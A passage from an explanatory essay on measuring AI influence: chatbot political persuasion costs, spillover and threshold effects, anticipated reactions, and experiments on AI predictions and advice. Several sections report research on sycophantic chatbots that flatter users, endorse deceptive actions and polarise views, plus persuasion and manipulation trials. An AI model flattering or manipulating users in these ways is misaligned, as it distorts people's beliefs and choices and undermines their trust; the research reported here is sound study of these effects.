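Chatbots were also difficult to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, and persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the chatbot had a 5-point effect on those 73, the average gain per person shown the advertisement was about 0.04 points. This is slightly less than the 0.05 points assumed for a YouTube advertisement, which persuades a far smaller share of the people who receive it but doesn't require them to start a conversation.

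### Stronger models and wider use

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (M. Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same immigration policy and found a larger effect than earlier models had. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If this larger effect faded at the same rate as the earlier one, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $31 per persuaded voter instead of $48.

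The cost would be higher if the election were further away, because the effect fades. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. Fifteen percent of 20 points is 3 points, which would bring the cost back up to about $80.

Campaigns still have trouble getting people to talk with their chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Over 10,000 of them replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting company Vector Political reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations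 from 2.5 million texts, or about one per 100 texts.

Many more people open a chatbot themselves. In the United States, 49% of adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In Britain, 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*).

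This wider use raises r mainly for the companies that run the chatbots. A campaign can't write the instructions for someone else's chatbot, so it still has to attract people to its own. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually varies much more than persuasiveness, so a developer with a mildly persuasive chatbot and millions of users could influence more votes than a campaign with a very persuasive chatbot that few people use.

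### A three-point effect in an election

Suppose a million people vote in a race between two candidates, and 5% of them (50,000 people) talk with an AI system that raises their chance of voting for the first candidate by 3 percentage points. That is about the difference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The AI changes 50,000 × 0.03 = 1,500 votes, so the first candidate's share rises by 0.15 points. If all those votes come from her opponent, his share falls by 0.15 points, and the margin moves by 0.3 points.

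This would reverse a result of 49.9% to 50.1%, but not one of 49.8% to 50.2%. If the 1,500 people would otherwise have stayed home, the margin would move by about half as much.

The calculation also assumes that the people who talk with the AI are as easy to persuade as the average voter. Suppose half of voters are undecided and the AI moves them by 6 points, while the other half have made up their minds and don't move at all. The average effect is still 3 points. But if only undecided voters talk with the AI, the candidate gains 0.3 points instead of 0.15, and if only committed voters do, she gains nothing. In general,

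$$\text{change in vote share} = r \times M + \text{cov}(r_i, M_i)$$

where $r_i$ is voter $i$'s chance of talking with the AI, $M_i$ is the AI's effect on that voter, and $r$ and $M$ are their averages. The covariance is positive if the people most likely to talk with the AI are also the easiest to persuade. A trial that pays everyone to talk can't estimate it.

### When people influence each other

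Two potential outcomes per person, one with the AI and one without it, are enough only if each person's response doesn't depend on who else gets the AI. Statisticians call such dependence interference.

Interference can make a trial understate an AI's total effect. Suppose the AI raises the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 60% in the treatment group, and those people then talk with friends in the control group, where the share rises from 50% to 52%. The measured effect is 8 points instead of 10, and it leaves out the 2 points gained in the control group, which the AI also caused.

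In other cases the total effect on a population is smaller than the trial suggests. When a navigation app sends a few drivers down a quiet side street, most of them may follow its advice. But if it sends everyone there, the street fills up and drivers start to ignore the app.

Researchers can measure these effects by randomizing whole groups. They could give an AI system to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns. To learn how the effect depends on the number of users, they could first randomize what share of each town gets the system and then randomize which residents get it. The table shows what such a trial might find.

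| Share of the town that gets the AI | Choose x among those who get it | Choose x among those who don't | Choose x in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None get it | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 51% | 52.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 56% | 62.4% |

A researcher who ran an ordinary trial in the second town would find an effect of 9 points. Multiplying this by 80% gives a predicted gain of 7.2 points if most of the town used the AI, but the actual gain is 12.4. People who don't use the AI are 6 points more likely to choose x when most of their neighbors use it.

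These designs need many more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If 1% of the variation in their choices comes from differences between towns, a trial with 1,000 people in each of 100 towns is about as precise as an ordinary trial with 9,100 people. But in elections, officials publish vote counts by precinct, so researchers could measure real votes without knowing how anyone voted.

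Influence can still spread from one town to the next, for instance through national news. If the whole country already uses a chatbot, there may be no town left to serve as a control.

### When both sides have AI

Campaigns usually compete for the same audience. The next table shows a candidate's vote share in a hypothetical race where either side can use an AI persuader.

| | Opponent's AI silent | Opponent's AI active |
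|---|---|---|
| Candidate's AI silent | 50% | 47% |
| Candidate's AI active | 53% | 50% |

If both sides use AI, the election result is the same as if neither does. Each side still has an M of 0.03, whatever the other does, because it would lose 3 points by stopping. Adding the two sides' power would give 0.06 for an election whose result AI did not change.

When Dahl, March and Nasatir compared senators in pairs, they measured each senator's influence twice, once when the other senator supported the proposal and once when he opposed it. A trial could do the same by randomizing exposure to both campaigns' chatbots. An argument might have less effect on people who have also heard the other side, in which case M would differ between the two columns.

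Hackenburg and colleagues are unsure whether AI would concentrate influence or spread it. Large companies and well-funded campaigns may get better systems, but cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Even if both sides have the same model, its developer could favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

A model might also be more persuasive for one political side than the other. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had four models argue against people's views on immigration and the minimum wage. Every model was more persuasive for the Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people 26 percentage points toward the Democratic position and 12 toward the Republican one. But people who started out on the Republican side heard the Democratic arguments, and vice versa, so the two groups may have differed in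 how open they were to persuasion. The choice of issues or the mix of people on Prolific could also explain the gap.

AI may replace other persuasion as well as compete with it. If a campaign replaces canvassers who would have moved people by 7 points with a chatbot that moves them by 13, it gains only 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list this displacement among the things researchers need to measure before they can estimate effects on society from effects per conversation.

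### Votes, thresholds and winners

A small difference in votes can decide an election, so an AI's power over who wins can be very different from its power over a single voter. Dahl's formula also applies to collective outcomes. In one of his examples, the chance that at least two-thirds of Democratic senators will support federal aid to education is 0.6. If Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, uses all his skill to win their support, the chance might rise to 0.8. Johnson's M for the group's decision is then 0.2, whatever his effect on each senator.

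The earlier AI system moved the margin by 0.3 points. Suppose a forecaster expects a tie, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. The AI then raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, so M for the election is 0.03. If the forecaster expects the candidate to lose by 8 points, changing the same number of votes raises her chance only from 2.3% to 2.7%, and M is 0.004.

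Thresholds can also magnify power. Suppose five committee members are each 50% likely to support a proposal, and an AI adviser raises this to 60%. If they decide independently, the chance of a majority rises from 50% to 68%. With 101 members it rises to 98%, so an M of 0.10 for each person becomes an M of 0.48 for the group. But if all the members respond to the advice in the same way, they act like one person, and M for the group is only 0.10.

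### One adviser for millions of people

Relatives, newspapers and colleagues also give biased advice, but many of their biases cancel out because they lean in different directions. An AI model that gives millions of people similar advice could have a much larger total effect, even if it influences each person no more than a human adviser would.

Suppose a million voters each get advice that changes their chance of voting for a candidate by 3 percentage points. If a single AI model advises them all in the same direction, the candidate's total changes by about 30,000 votes. If 1,000 human advisers each advise 1,000 of the voters instead, each adviser changes the total by about 30 votes. When each adviser is equally likely to favor either side, independently of the others, most of these changes cancel out, and the typical net change is about 950 votes.

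Human advisers aren't really independent, since many of them read the same news. If $k$ advisers have equal audiences and the correlation between any two advisers' leanings is $\rho$, then

$$\text{typical net change} = N M \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With 1,000 advisers and a correlation of only 0.1, the typical change is about 9,500 votes. The formula also suggests that competition between AI companies provides little protection if their models lean the same way. The three models that Potter and colleagues tested with voters in 2024 all favored Biden. But a chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear would push people in opposite directions, so it could influence many of them without changing the total much.

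Many users can also get the same factual mistake from a chatbot. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A popular chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline could mislead users across a whole state.

### Evidence from real elections

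There is little evidence on how chatbots affect real votes. The most relevant experiments took place around the American elections of November 2024, and their chatbots were designed to inform people rather than persuade them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to learn about ballot measures from a chatbot, BallotBot, or from an ordinary digital voter guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident. It had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or which way they said they had voted.

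*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used its chatbot reported higher intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party. Both experiments relied on what people said about their own voting, and neither provides much evidence about a chatbot that tries to win votes for someone.

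Campaigns have used chatbots of that kind, but Wisconsin Public Radio's report on the Supreme Court election mentions no randomized comparison. Taylor won easily, but her win doesn't show whether the texts helped. Even if each of the 10,000 people who replied became 20 percentage points more likely to vote for her, she would have gained 2,000 votes, equal to 0.18% of the number of people who received texts.

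A trial would have had trouble detecting this effect. Suppose the campaign had texted a random half of those 1.1 million voters, all 1.1 million had voted, and researchers could see every ballot. With the vote split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 0.19 points on either side of the estimate, slightly more than the effect. The interval would be wider if researchers had only precinct totals. A campaign's chatbot could therefore decide a very close race through an effect too small for even a huge field trial to detect reliably.

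## What do trials miss when people act on what they expect of the AI?

Suppose a company uses an AI system to check some of the expense claims in some of its offices. Employees there know about the AI but not which claims it will check, and 2% of the claims they file are false. In the offices that don't use the AI, 12% are false. The company can run two different trials of the AI's effect on honesty.

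| What the company randomizes | False claims with the AI | False claims without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files the AI checks | 2% | 2% | 0 pp |
| Which offices use the AI | 2% | 12% | 10 pp |

In the first trial, employees file their claims before the AI checks or skips them, so the check comes too late to change what they wrote. They are honest because they expect a check, and that expectation is the same for every claim. The second trial randomizes whole offices, and the AI makes claims 10 percentage points more likely to be honest.

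Counting the claims that the AI rejects would miss the ones that employees don't file because they expect it to reject them. Suppose each office files 10,000 claims a year and the AI catches every false one. It rejects 200 claims and deters employees from filing 1,000 others. If employees feared it more, they would file fewer false claims, so it would reject fewer.

### The rule of anticipated reactions

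The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions, and later returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government*. In one of his examples, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could think of only one time when public opinion had forced the office to change its policy, in a dispute over Venezuela. Crowe seemed to think the public had little influence. But officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans, and they avoided plans that would get them into trouble.

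Friedrich thought such influence could be disastrous. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight Germany because he believed an announcement would bring down the cabinet. The public influenced British policy without doing anything.

According to the rule, if we can trace even one reversed decision to a person or group, they probably have much more influence in the same setting than the reversal shows, because officials who have had to back down once will try to avoid doing so again. Crowe took the Venezuela dispute as the exception, but Friedrich saw it as a sign of what was happening the rest of the time.

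Lukes makes a similar point about people who censor themselves because they anticipate how the powerful will react. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions for a power relation exclude this kind of influence. Dahl required A to act before B responds, but the employees respond to a check that hasn't happened and may never happen.

Choosing an earlier act partly fixes the formula. If A's act is the company's decision to use the AI, it comes before the claims, and M for an honest claim is 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10. This works less well if people's expectations are wrong. Suppose half the employees in the control offices have heard a false rumor that the AI checks their claims too. If they behave like employees who have the AI, the control offices' rate of false claims is 7% instead of 12%, and the measured effect is only 5 points.

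The encyclopedia article *Power* lists three properties that scholars use to define both causation and power: the two things vary together, one comes before the other, and the relation runs in one direction. Anticipation can hide all three. When employees are honest because they expect an AI to check their claims, false claims don't vary with the checks, the claims come before the checks, and the AI's workload depends on the employees as much as their honesty depends on the AI.

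Herbert Simon discussed the problem of telling who influences whom in *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953). He treated influence as a causal relation. Anticipated reactions add feedback to it, because an official's policy depends on how the public would react, and the public's reaction depends on the policy. Researchers who observe only behavior will have trouble separating the two directions of influence, so they also need evidence about what people expect.

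An experiment can supply that evidence by randomizing what people expect of the AI separately from what the AI does. For example, the company could tell some offices that the AI will check their claims, then run it in only half of them.

| Offices that expect checks | False claims in the first month | False claims after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The AI checks | 2% | 2% |
| The AI doesn't check | 2% | 9% |

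In the first month, checking seems to have no effect. After a year, employees in the unchecked offices have noticed that nobody ever questions their claims, and the difference between checked and unchecked offices is 7 points. The checks matter because they keep employees expecting to be checked, so someone relying on a short trial would wrongly conclude that the company could announce the AI and never switch it on.

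### The commensurability problem

Expectations also cause problems when people know how a trial works. An act can affect people both directly and through what it reveals. *The Commensurability Problem* (Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson, 2020) shows that even sound randomization can change what an act reveals, so a study may estimate something other than what the researchers wanted to know.

The main example is protest. A crowd may influence a government because it blocks the streets or because it shows how angry people are. Researchers can't randomize protests, so they often compare days with good and bad weather, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics. But the government can see the weather too, and it knows that a crowd in the sunshine reveals less anger than the same crowd in the rain.

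In the simplest version of their model, a group of citizens is angry with probability $p$ and otherwise only mildly discontented. The cost of protesting is equally likely to be high or low. An angry group always protests, while a mild one protests only when the cost is low. The government sees whether there is a protest and forms a belief $q$, the probability that the group is angry. Its response, which we can think of as the size of its concessions, is

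$$r = \begin{cases} a_1 + b_1 q^g & \text{if there is a protest} \\ a_0 + b_0 q^g & \text{if there is none} \end{cases}$$

where $a_1 > a_0 > 0$, $b_1 \ge b_0 > 0$ and $g > 0$. The $a$ terms are the direct response to having people in the streets, and the $b$ terms are the response to what the government believes. If $g$ is 1, concessions rise in proportion to the belief. If $g$ is larger, the government concedes little until it is nearly certain that people are angry.

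Suppose first that the government can't see the cost. All angry groups protest and so do half of the mild ones, so a protest raises the government's belief from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. No protest means that the group must be mild, and the belief falls to 0. The total effect of a protest is therefore

$$T_{\text{hidden}} = a_1 - a_0 + b_1\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}\right)^g$$

Now suppose the government sees the cost. When it is low, everyone protests, so the protest reveals nothing and the belief stays at $p$. When it is high, only angry groups protest, and the government learns the truth either way. A researcher compares the average response at low and high cost, then divides by $1-p$, the amount by which low cost raises the chance of a protest. The result is

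$$T_{\text{visible}} = a_1 - a_0 + b_1\,\frac{p^g - p}{1-p}$$

The two are never equal. To see how far apart they can be, suppose $p = 1/2$, $a_1 - a_0 = 1$, and $b_1 = b_0 = 3$. Then the direct effect, which holds the government's belief fixed, is 1.

| $g$ | Total effect, hidden cost | Estimate, visible cost | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | −0.5 | 1 |

The study in the second row finds that protests backfire, although a protest would win concessions if the government couldn't see how hard it was to stage. Sunny weather leads to more protests but makes each one less informative, so a government that responds mainly when it is nearly certain concedes less on average.

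### Two theorems

Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson prove more general results by comparing each study with an ideal experiment, in which the decision-maker observes the treatment (the protest) but nothing about the process that produced it. An actual experiment is "commensurate" with the ideal one for a given effect if its estimate equals that effect for almost every pair of shocks, such as sun and rain, and almost every prior belief $p$.

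According to the first theorem, an experiment is commensurate for the total effect if and only if the treatment is a sufficient statistic for the decision-maker's information about the underlying state, which here is how angry the citizens are. In other words, once the treatment is known, nothing else the decision-maker knows would improve a guess about the state. The condition fails if the government can see the weather, because the weather helps it judge from the crowd how angry the citizens are.

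The second theorem covers experiments in which the decision-maker does have such extra information. These are commensurate for the direct effect if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The experiment's information effect is zero for almost every pair of shocks.
2. For almost every shock, the average response is the sum of one part that depends only on the treatment and another that depends only on beliefs.

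Both rows of the table meet the second condition, because $b_1$ equals $b_0$, but only the first row meets the first condition. The government's beliefs average to $p$ whether the cost is high or low, so they cancel out when its response is proportional to them, but not when its response is curved.

These conditions can be met. Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson think that a study of American bombing in Vietnam probably estimates the total effect. It compared hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold in the algorithm that guided the bombing, and the insurgents presumably couldn't tell which hamlets were near a threshold. By contrast, studies of whether a woman's narrow election victory encourages other women to run can't estimate the total effect. Potential candidates see the vote totals as well as the winner, so they learn the same thing about voters' prejudice from a near-tie whoever wins.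 Such studies may still isolate the direct effect, if having a woman in office encourages other women equally whatever they believe about the voters.

### AI advice from a known lottery

With AI advice, the underlying state might be whether a patient is seriously ill, and the treatment might be an alert on the doctor's screen. Suppose that, for otherwise similar patients, doctors order a scan 20% of the time without an alert and 50% of the time after an alert based on the AI's prediction. A hospital then runs a trial that assigns alerts by lottery, and tells the doctors so. Doctors now learn nothing about the patient from an alert, but it may still remind a busy doctor to consider a scan, so the scan rate rises from 20% to 24%. M is 0.04 in the trial and 0.30 in ordinary use.

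In the known lottery, the alert carries no information, so the first condition of the second theorem holds. The second condition determines whether 0.04 is also the direct effect in ordinary use. If a reminder matters more to a doctor who already suspects that something is wrong, the direct effect will be larger than 0.04 when the alert also raises suspicion.

Few real trials go this far. In Wisconsin, a lottery decided whether the judge saw the risk score, but the score still described the defendant. The lottery removed only whatever the judge might have learned from someone's decision to show it. The problem is more serious for trials that randomize the content of advice. Doctors who knew that researchers had planted errors in some recommendations would have good reason to discount all of them, so telling doctors about the errors would change the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

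Persuasion trials often randomize content as well. If people know that a chatbot's side was assigned at random, the side it takes is no evidence about which side is right, and only its arguments can persuade them. When a chatbot volunteers the same view during an ordinary conversation, people may also be swayed because they see it as a well-informed adviser's judgment. A trial in which participants know about the random assignment would not measure that influence.

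Hiding the randomization from participants brings a trial closer to the ideal experiment. The Powermeter extension rearranged Google's results without telling people, so they could still treat the top position as a sign of relevance, as they would in an ordinary search. If the extension had labeled the order as random, the top result would presumably have lost some of its advantage. The theorems establish only that such quantities differ, and the difference could be small when people judge advice almost entirely by its content.

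### Giving up a sure dollar

In some experiments, the treatment is what people are led to expect of the AI. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told people that an AI had predicted what they would choose and tested whether this changed their choice. The AI systems made no real predictions.

The task was based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The participant then took either Box B alone or both boxes, knowing that the contents could no longer change.

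| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whether Box B holds $3 or nothing. But someone who sees their choice as evidence of the AI's prediction may expect $3 from taking only Box B and $1 from taking both. In the control groups, a random process filled Box B, so the choice couldn't be evidence of what was in it.

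In the first study, with 200 people, 41% gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% of the control group. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for those who were only told about the AI and 42% for those who first exchanged messages with it, compared with 15.3% in both control groups.

Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the share who do something divided by the share who don't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. M was 0.15 in the first study and about 0.28 in the second.

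The people in the control groups who also left a dollar behind may have misunderstood the task or felt like gambling. It is less clear why the AI had its effect. People in the AI groups of the second study thought its predictions were about 62% accurate, although nobody had given them any information about that. If $q$ is the accuracy, a person who treats the choice as evidence expects $3q$ dollars from taking only Box B and $1 + 3(1-q)$ from taking both. Taking only Box B is better if

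$$3q > 4 - 3q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The average belief of 62% is slightly too low for this. Some people must have believed the accuracy was higher, but those who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs on average, so this kind of calculation can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they feel they should do what they expect to do.

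Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In a third study, 303 people read about similar choices in everyday situations, such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people respond more to a predictor's authority than to the technology.

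In a fourth study, 201 people did the original task five times and saw the results. For some of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share taking only Box B fell over the five rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, about twice the share in the second study's control groups. This comparison across studies is weaker than one within a single study.

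Across both versions of this study, the accuracy of the fixed predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise also has a simple explanation, since people who keep finding Box B empty have a good reason to take the dollar in Box A as well. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might still think the AI had improved.

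### Adapting to an AI that learns, assesses or recommends

People also change their behavior when they expect an AI to learn from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers. Across five experiments, these people gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not benefit from the training. They kept giving up money in a later session, when their answers no longer trained an AI.

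In the usual kind of trial, researchers would randomize which offers the finished AI made. They would learn how people respond to those offers, but not how the AI had changed the people who trained it. The results also mean that the training data is less reliable, because people behave differently when they are training the AI.

Job applicants have more at stake. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive and emotional than people who expected a human assessor. They seemed to believe an AI would value this.

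An employer could easily make the same mistake as the first expenses trial. If it collected applications and then randomized whether an AI or a person scored them, it would learn how the scores differ, but all the applicants would have written for the same expected reader. To measure the effect on applicants, it would have to randomize what it tells them about the assessor before they apply.

People also act on what they expect of recommendation algorithms. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and varied what they told listeners about its algorithm. Listeners who were told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as listeners who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they also adapt their behavior to the algorithm on real platforms, and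 some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to be shown too much of it. Such people click partly to influence the algorithm, so a trial that uses their clicks as a record of their tastes will mismeasure those tastes.

The people who make content adapt as well, like the video creators that Hardt and colleagues describe. An experiment like Powermeter can't detect such changes, because no one will redesign a website for a ranking that appears in only 85 people's browsers. It measures how a ranking affects the people who see it, but not how website owners have already changed their pages because they expected that ranking.

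Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of creators that the algorithm will favor longer videos, then comparing the videos the two halves make. Creators would have to believe the announcement, and because they talk to each other, the control group might soon hear about it.

### A chatbot that anticipates the user

The way developers train chatbots also favors answers that anticipate what the user seems to want, whether or not anyone intended that. The training relies partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in developers' training data, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

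In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

The resulting chatbot resembles Dahl's chameleon, the senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it. Suppose 50 of 100 users are already inclined to quit their jobs and the other 50 to stay. A chatbot that guesses every user's inclination correctly advises the first group to quit and the second to stay, and all 100 follow its advice. The follow rate is 100%, but M is zero if they would all have done the same without the chatbot. In Friedrich's terms, the users are like the British public, and the chatbot is like the Foreign Office.

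Choosing the chatbot's recommendations by coin flip would break this link, as it would for the chameleon, but researchers would then be testing a chatbot that no longer anticipates its users. To find out what flattery does, they have to compare a chatbot that flatters people with one that doesn't.

A flattering chatbot is only partly like the chameleon, because its agreement can make people surer of themselves, while the chameleon's vote didn't change anybody's mind. Suppose half of a group rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and half rate it at 60, and the chatbot moves each person 5 points further in the direction they already lean. The average stays at 50, so a trial that measured only the average would show no effect, even though the gap between the two halves has grown from 20 points to 30.

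*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four AI models. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Flattery also made people rate themselves higher on traits such as intelligence.

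An AI's agreement can also affect what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a version that didn't flatter them.

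These outcomes are intentions measured right after a conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may still apologize later. But the direction of the effect matters for measuring power, because a chatbot can change what a user does while following the user's lead. Someone who is undecided about apologizing but leans slightly against it may get the answer they wanted and then not apologize, when a friend would have talked them into it.

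Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on such ratings would reinforce the flattery. We can't count on people to correct for flattery the way they did for persuasion when warned that a political chatbot might be trying to persuade them, because participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

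## Does a large effect show power over people or only useful information?

Suppose an AI health assistant warns patients that their blood thinner is dangerous when taken with another of their drugs. Without the warning, 10% of them switch to a weaker blood thinner. With it, 50% do, so M is 0.40. If the warning discourages nobody from switching, it changes 400 decisions per 1,000 patients. M is the same whether the warning is true and saves some of these patients from serious bleeding, or false and leaves them needlessly exposed to strokes.

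### Interests and intentions

By Dahl's formula, whoever controls the assistant has the same power over the patients in both cases. Dahl wrote that M, the amount of power A has over B, is independent of A's intent, and the formula doesn't include what is good for B.

Lukes originally disagreed, and in 1974 he defined power so that A's power over B always harms B's interests, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. On that definition, only the false warning is an exercise of power. By 2005 Lukes thought this was a mistake, because teachers, parents and seat-belt laws can have power over people and benefit them. He still defined power by its effect on interests, but now required it to benefit A rather than harm B.

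Baldwin objects that this makes it hard to analyze Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which turned out badly for Japan. The false warning raises the same difficulty, because it is an exercise of power if a rival drug company planted it to sell the weaker drug, but not if it came from a software error that only brought the developer lawsuits, even though the same 400 patients switched in both cases.

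Lukes's best argument is that people study power largely to find out who dominates whom, and a measure that can't distinguish a lie from a helpful warning leaves that out. He accepts that people's interests are hard to establish, but thinks researchers may have to try anyway. Asking the patients wouldn't settle whether a warning served their interests, since those who believe a false one may be grateful for it.

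Dahl's most compelling reply, in Baldwin's view, is that we can define power and interests separately and still say everything we want to say. We can report that a warning changed 400 decisions and report separately that it harmed the patients. Interests also conflict. Baldwin criticizes Lukes's discussion of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, because Lukes assumed they could have cleaner air without losing jobs. Even after a true warning, a patient has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of a stroke. If power depended on interests, we couldn't calculate M until we had decided which risk was worse for each patient.

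The separate definitions work better for trials. They also give a reason to worry about useful advice. If patients can't tell a true warning from a false one, the 0.40 for the true warning is evidence of how much a false one could affect their decisions. Lukes's objection is still a good reason to measure more than M.

Whether an effect counts as power may also depend on intent. Baldwin argues that Dahl's phrase about A "getting" B to do something implied a purpose. That may be right about the verbal definition, but it doesn't fit what Dahl said about M. In a 1976 textbook, Dahl followed his student Jack Nagel and revised his definition so that influence starts from A's preferences. Under the revised definition, a false warning that nobody wanted would not be influence, unless the AI itself had preferences. A trial can estimate the warning's effect, but finding out whether anyone intended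 it takes other evidence, such as the assistant's instructions.

### Telling the two warnings apart

Researchers can learn more by varying whether the advice is true and calculating M separately for each version. Among patients who can't check the warning, M might be 0.40 for both versions. Among pharmacists, who know which drugs interact, it might be 0.45 for the true warning and 0.05 for the false one. The gap between the two figures measures how closely people's decisions follow the facts. The physicians who used CORA fell between these two groups, because they accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice. The lack of a gap among patients doesn't necessarily mean they were deceived, because it can be sensible to trust a reliable source without checking it.

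Researchers can also vary whether people know the AI's aim. In trials by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, about half of a political chatbot's effect depended on people not knowing, or not thinking about, its aim.

Telling patients that a drug company wrote the assistant's instructions does not reliably separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of information. Patients who know this may ignore a true warning, and they may still believe a false one if they have no way to check it.

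A trial could give a random half of patients the chance to decline the conversation or ask somebody else, as a worried patient can in ordinary life by calling a pharmacist. If being able to ask a pharmacist left M at 0.40 for the true warning and cut it to 0.05 for the false one, the false warning's power would depend largely on patients having nobody else to ask. In the manipulation trial by Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, participants had to exchange at least five messages with the AI. They also couldn't leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the organizations that participants thought they were supporting. The results therefore apply to people who can't look anything up.

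In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, learning the correct answer after each conversation also helped people, who then followed a consistently wrong AI much less often. This shows how correction affects later decisions. To learn whether it would also change the original decision, researchers would have to let people make that decision again.

The most informative version of the trial would give everyone, including the control group, the facts at the end. For safety, it would have to use written cases instead of real patients. The table shows the share of patients who would choose to switch in such a trial.

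| | Warned, before the facts | Not warned, before the facts | Warned, after the facts | Not warned, after the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| False warning | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

M starts at 0.40 and ends at zero in both rows, but a different group changes its mind in each. After a true warning, the control group moves to match the warned group, while after a false one, the warned group goes back to what it would have done anyway. Which group changes therefore shows whether the AI moved people toward the choice they would make with better information. This gives Lukes some of what he wants without putting interests into the definition of power.

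Real results would be less clear, because some people might keep a false belief even after a correction, and choosing which facts to present is itself a way to influence people. Researchers can agree much more easily on whether two drugs interact than on a neutral summary of immigration policy.

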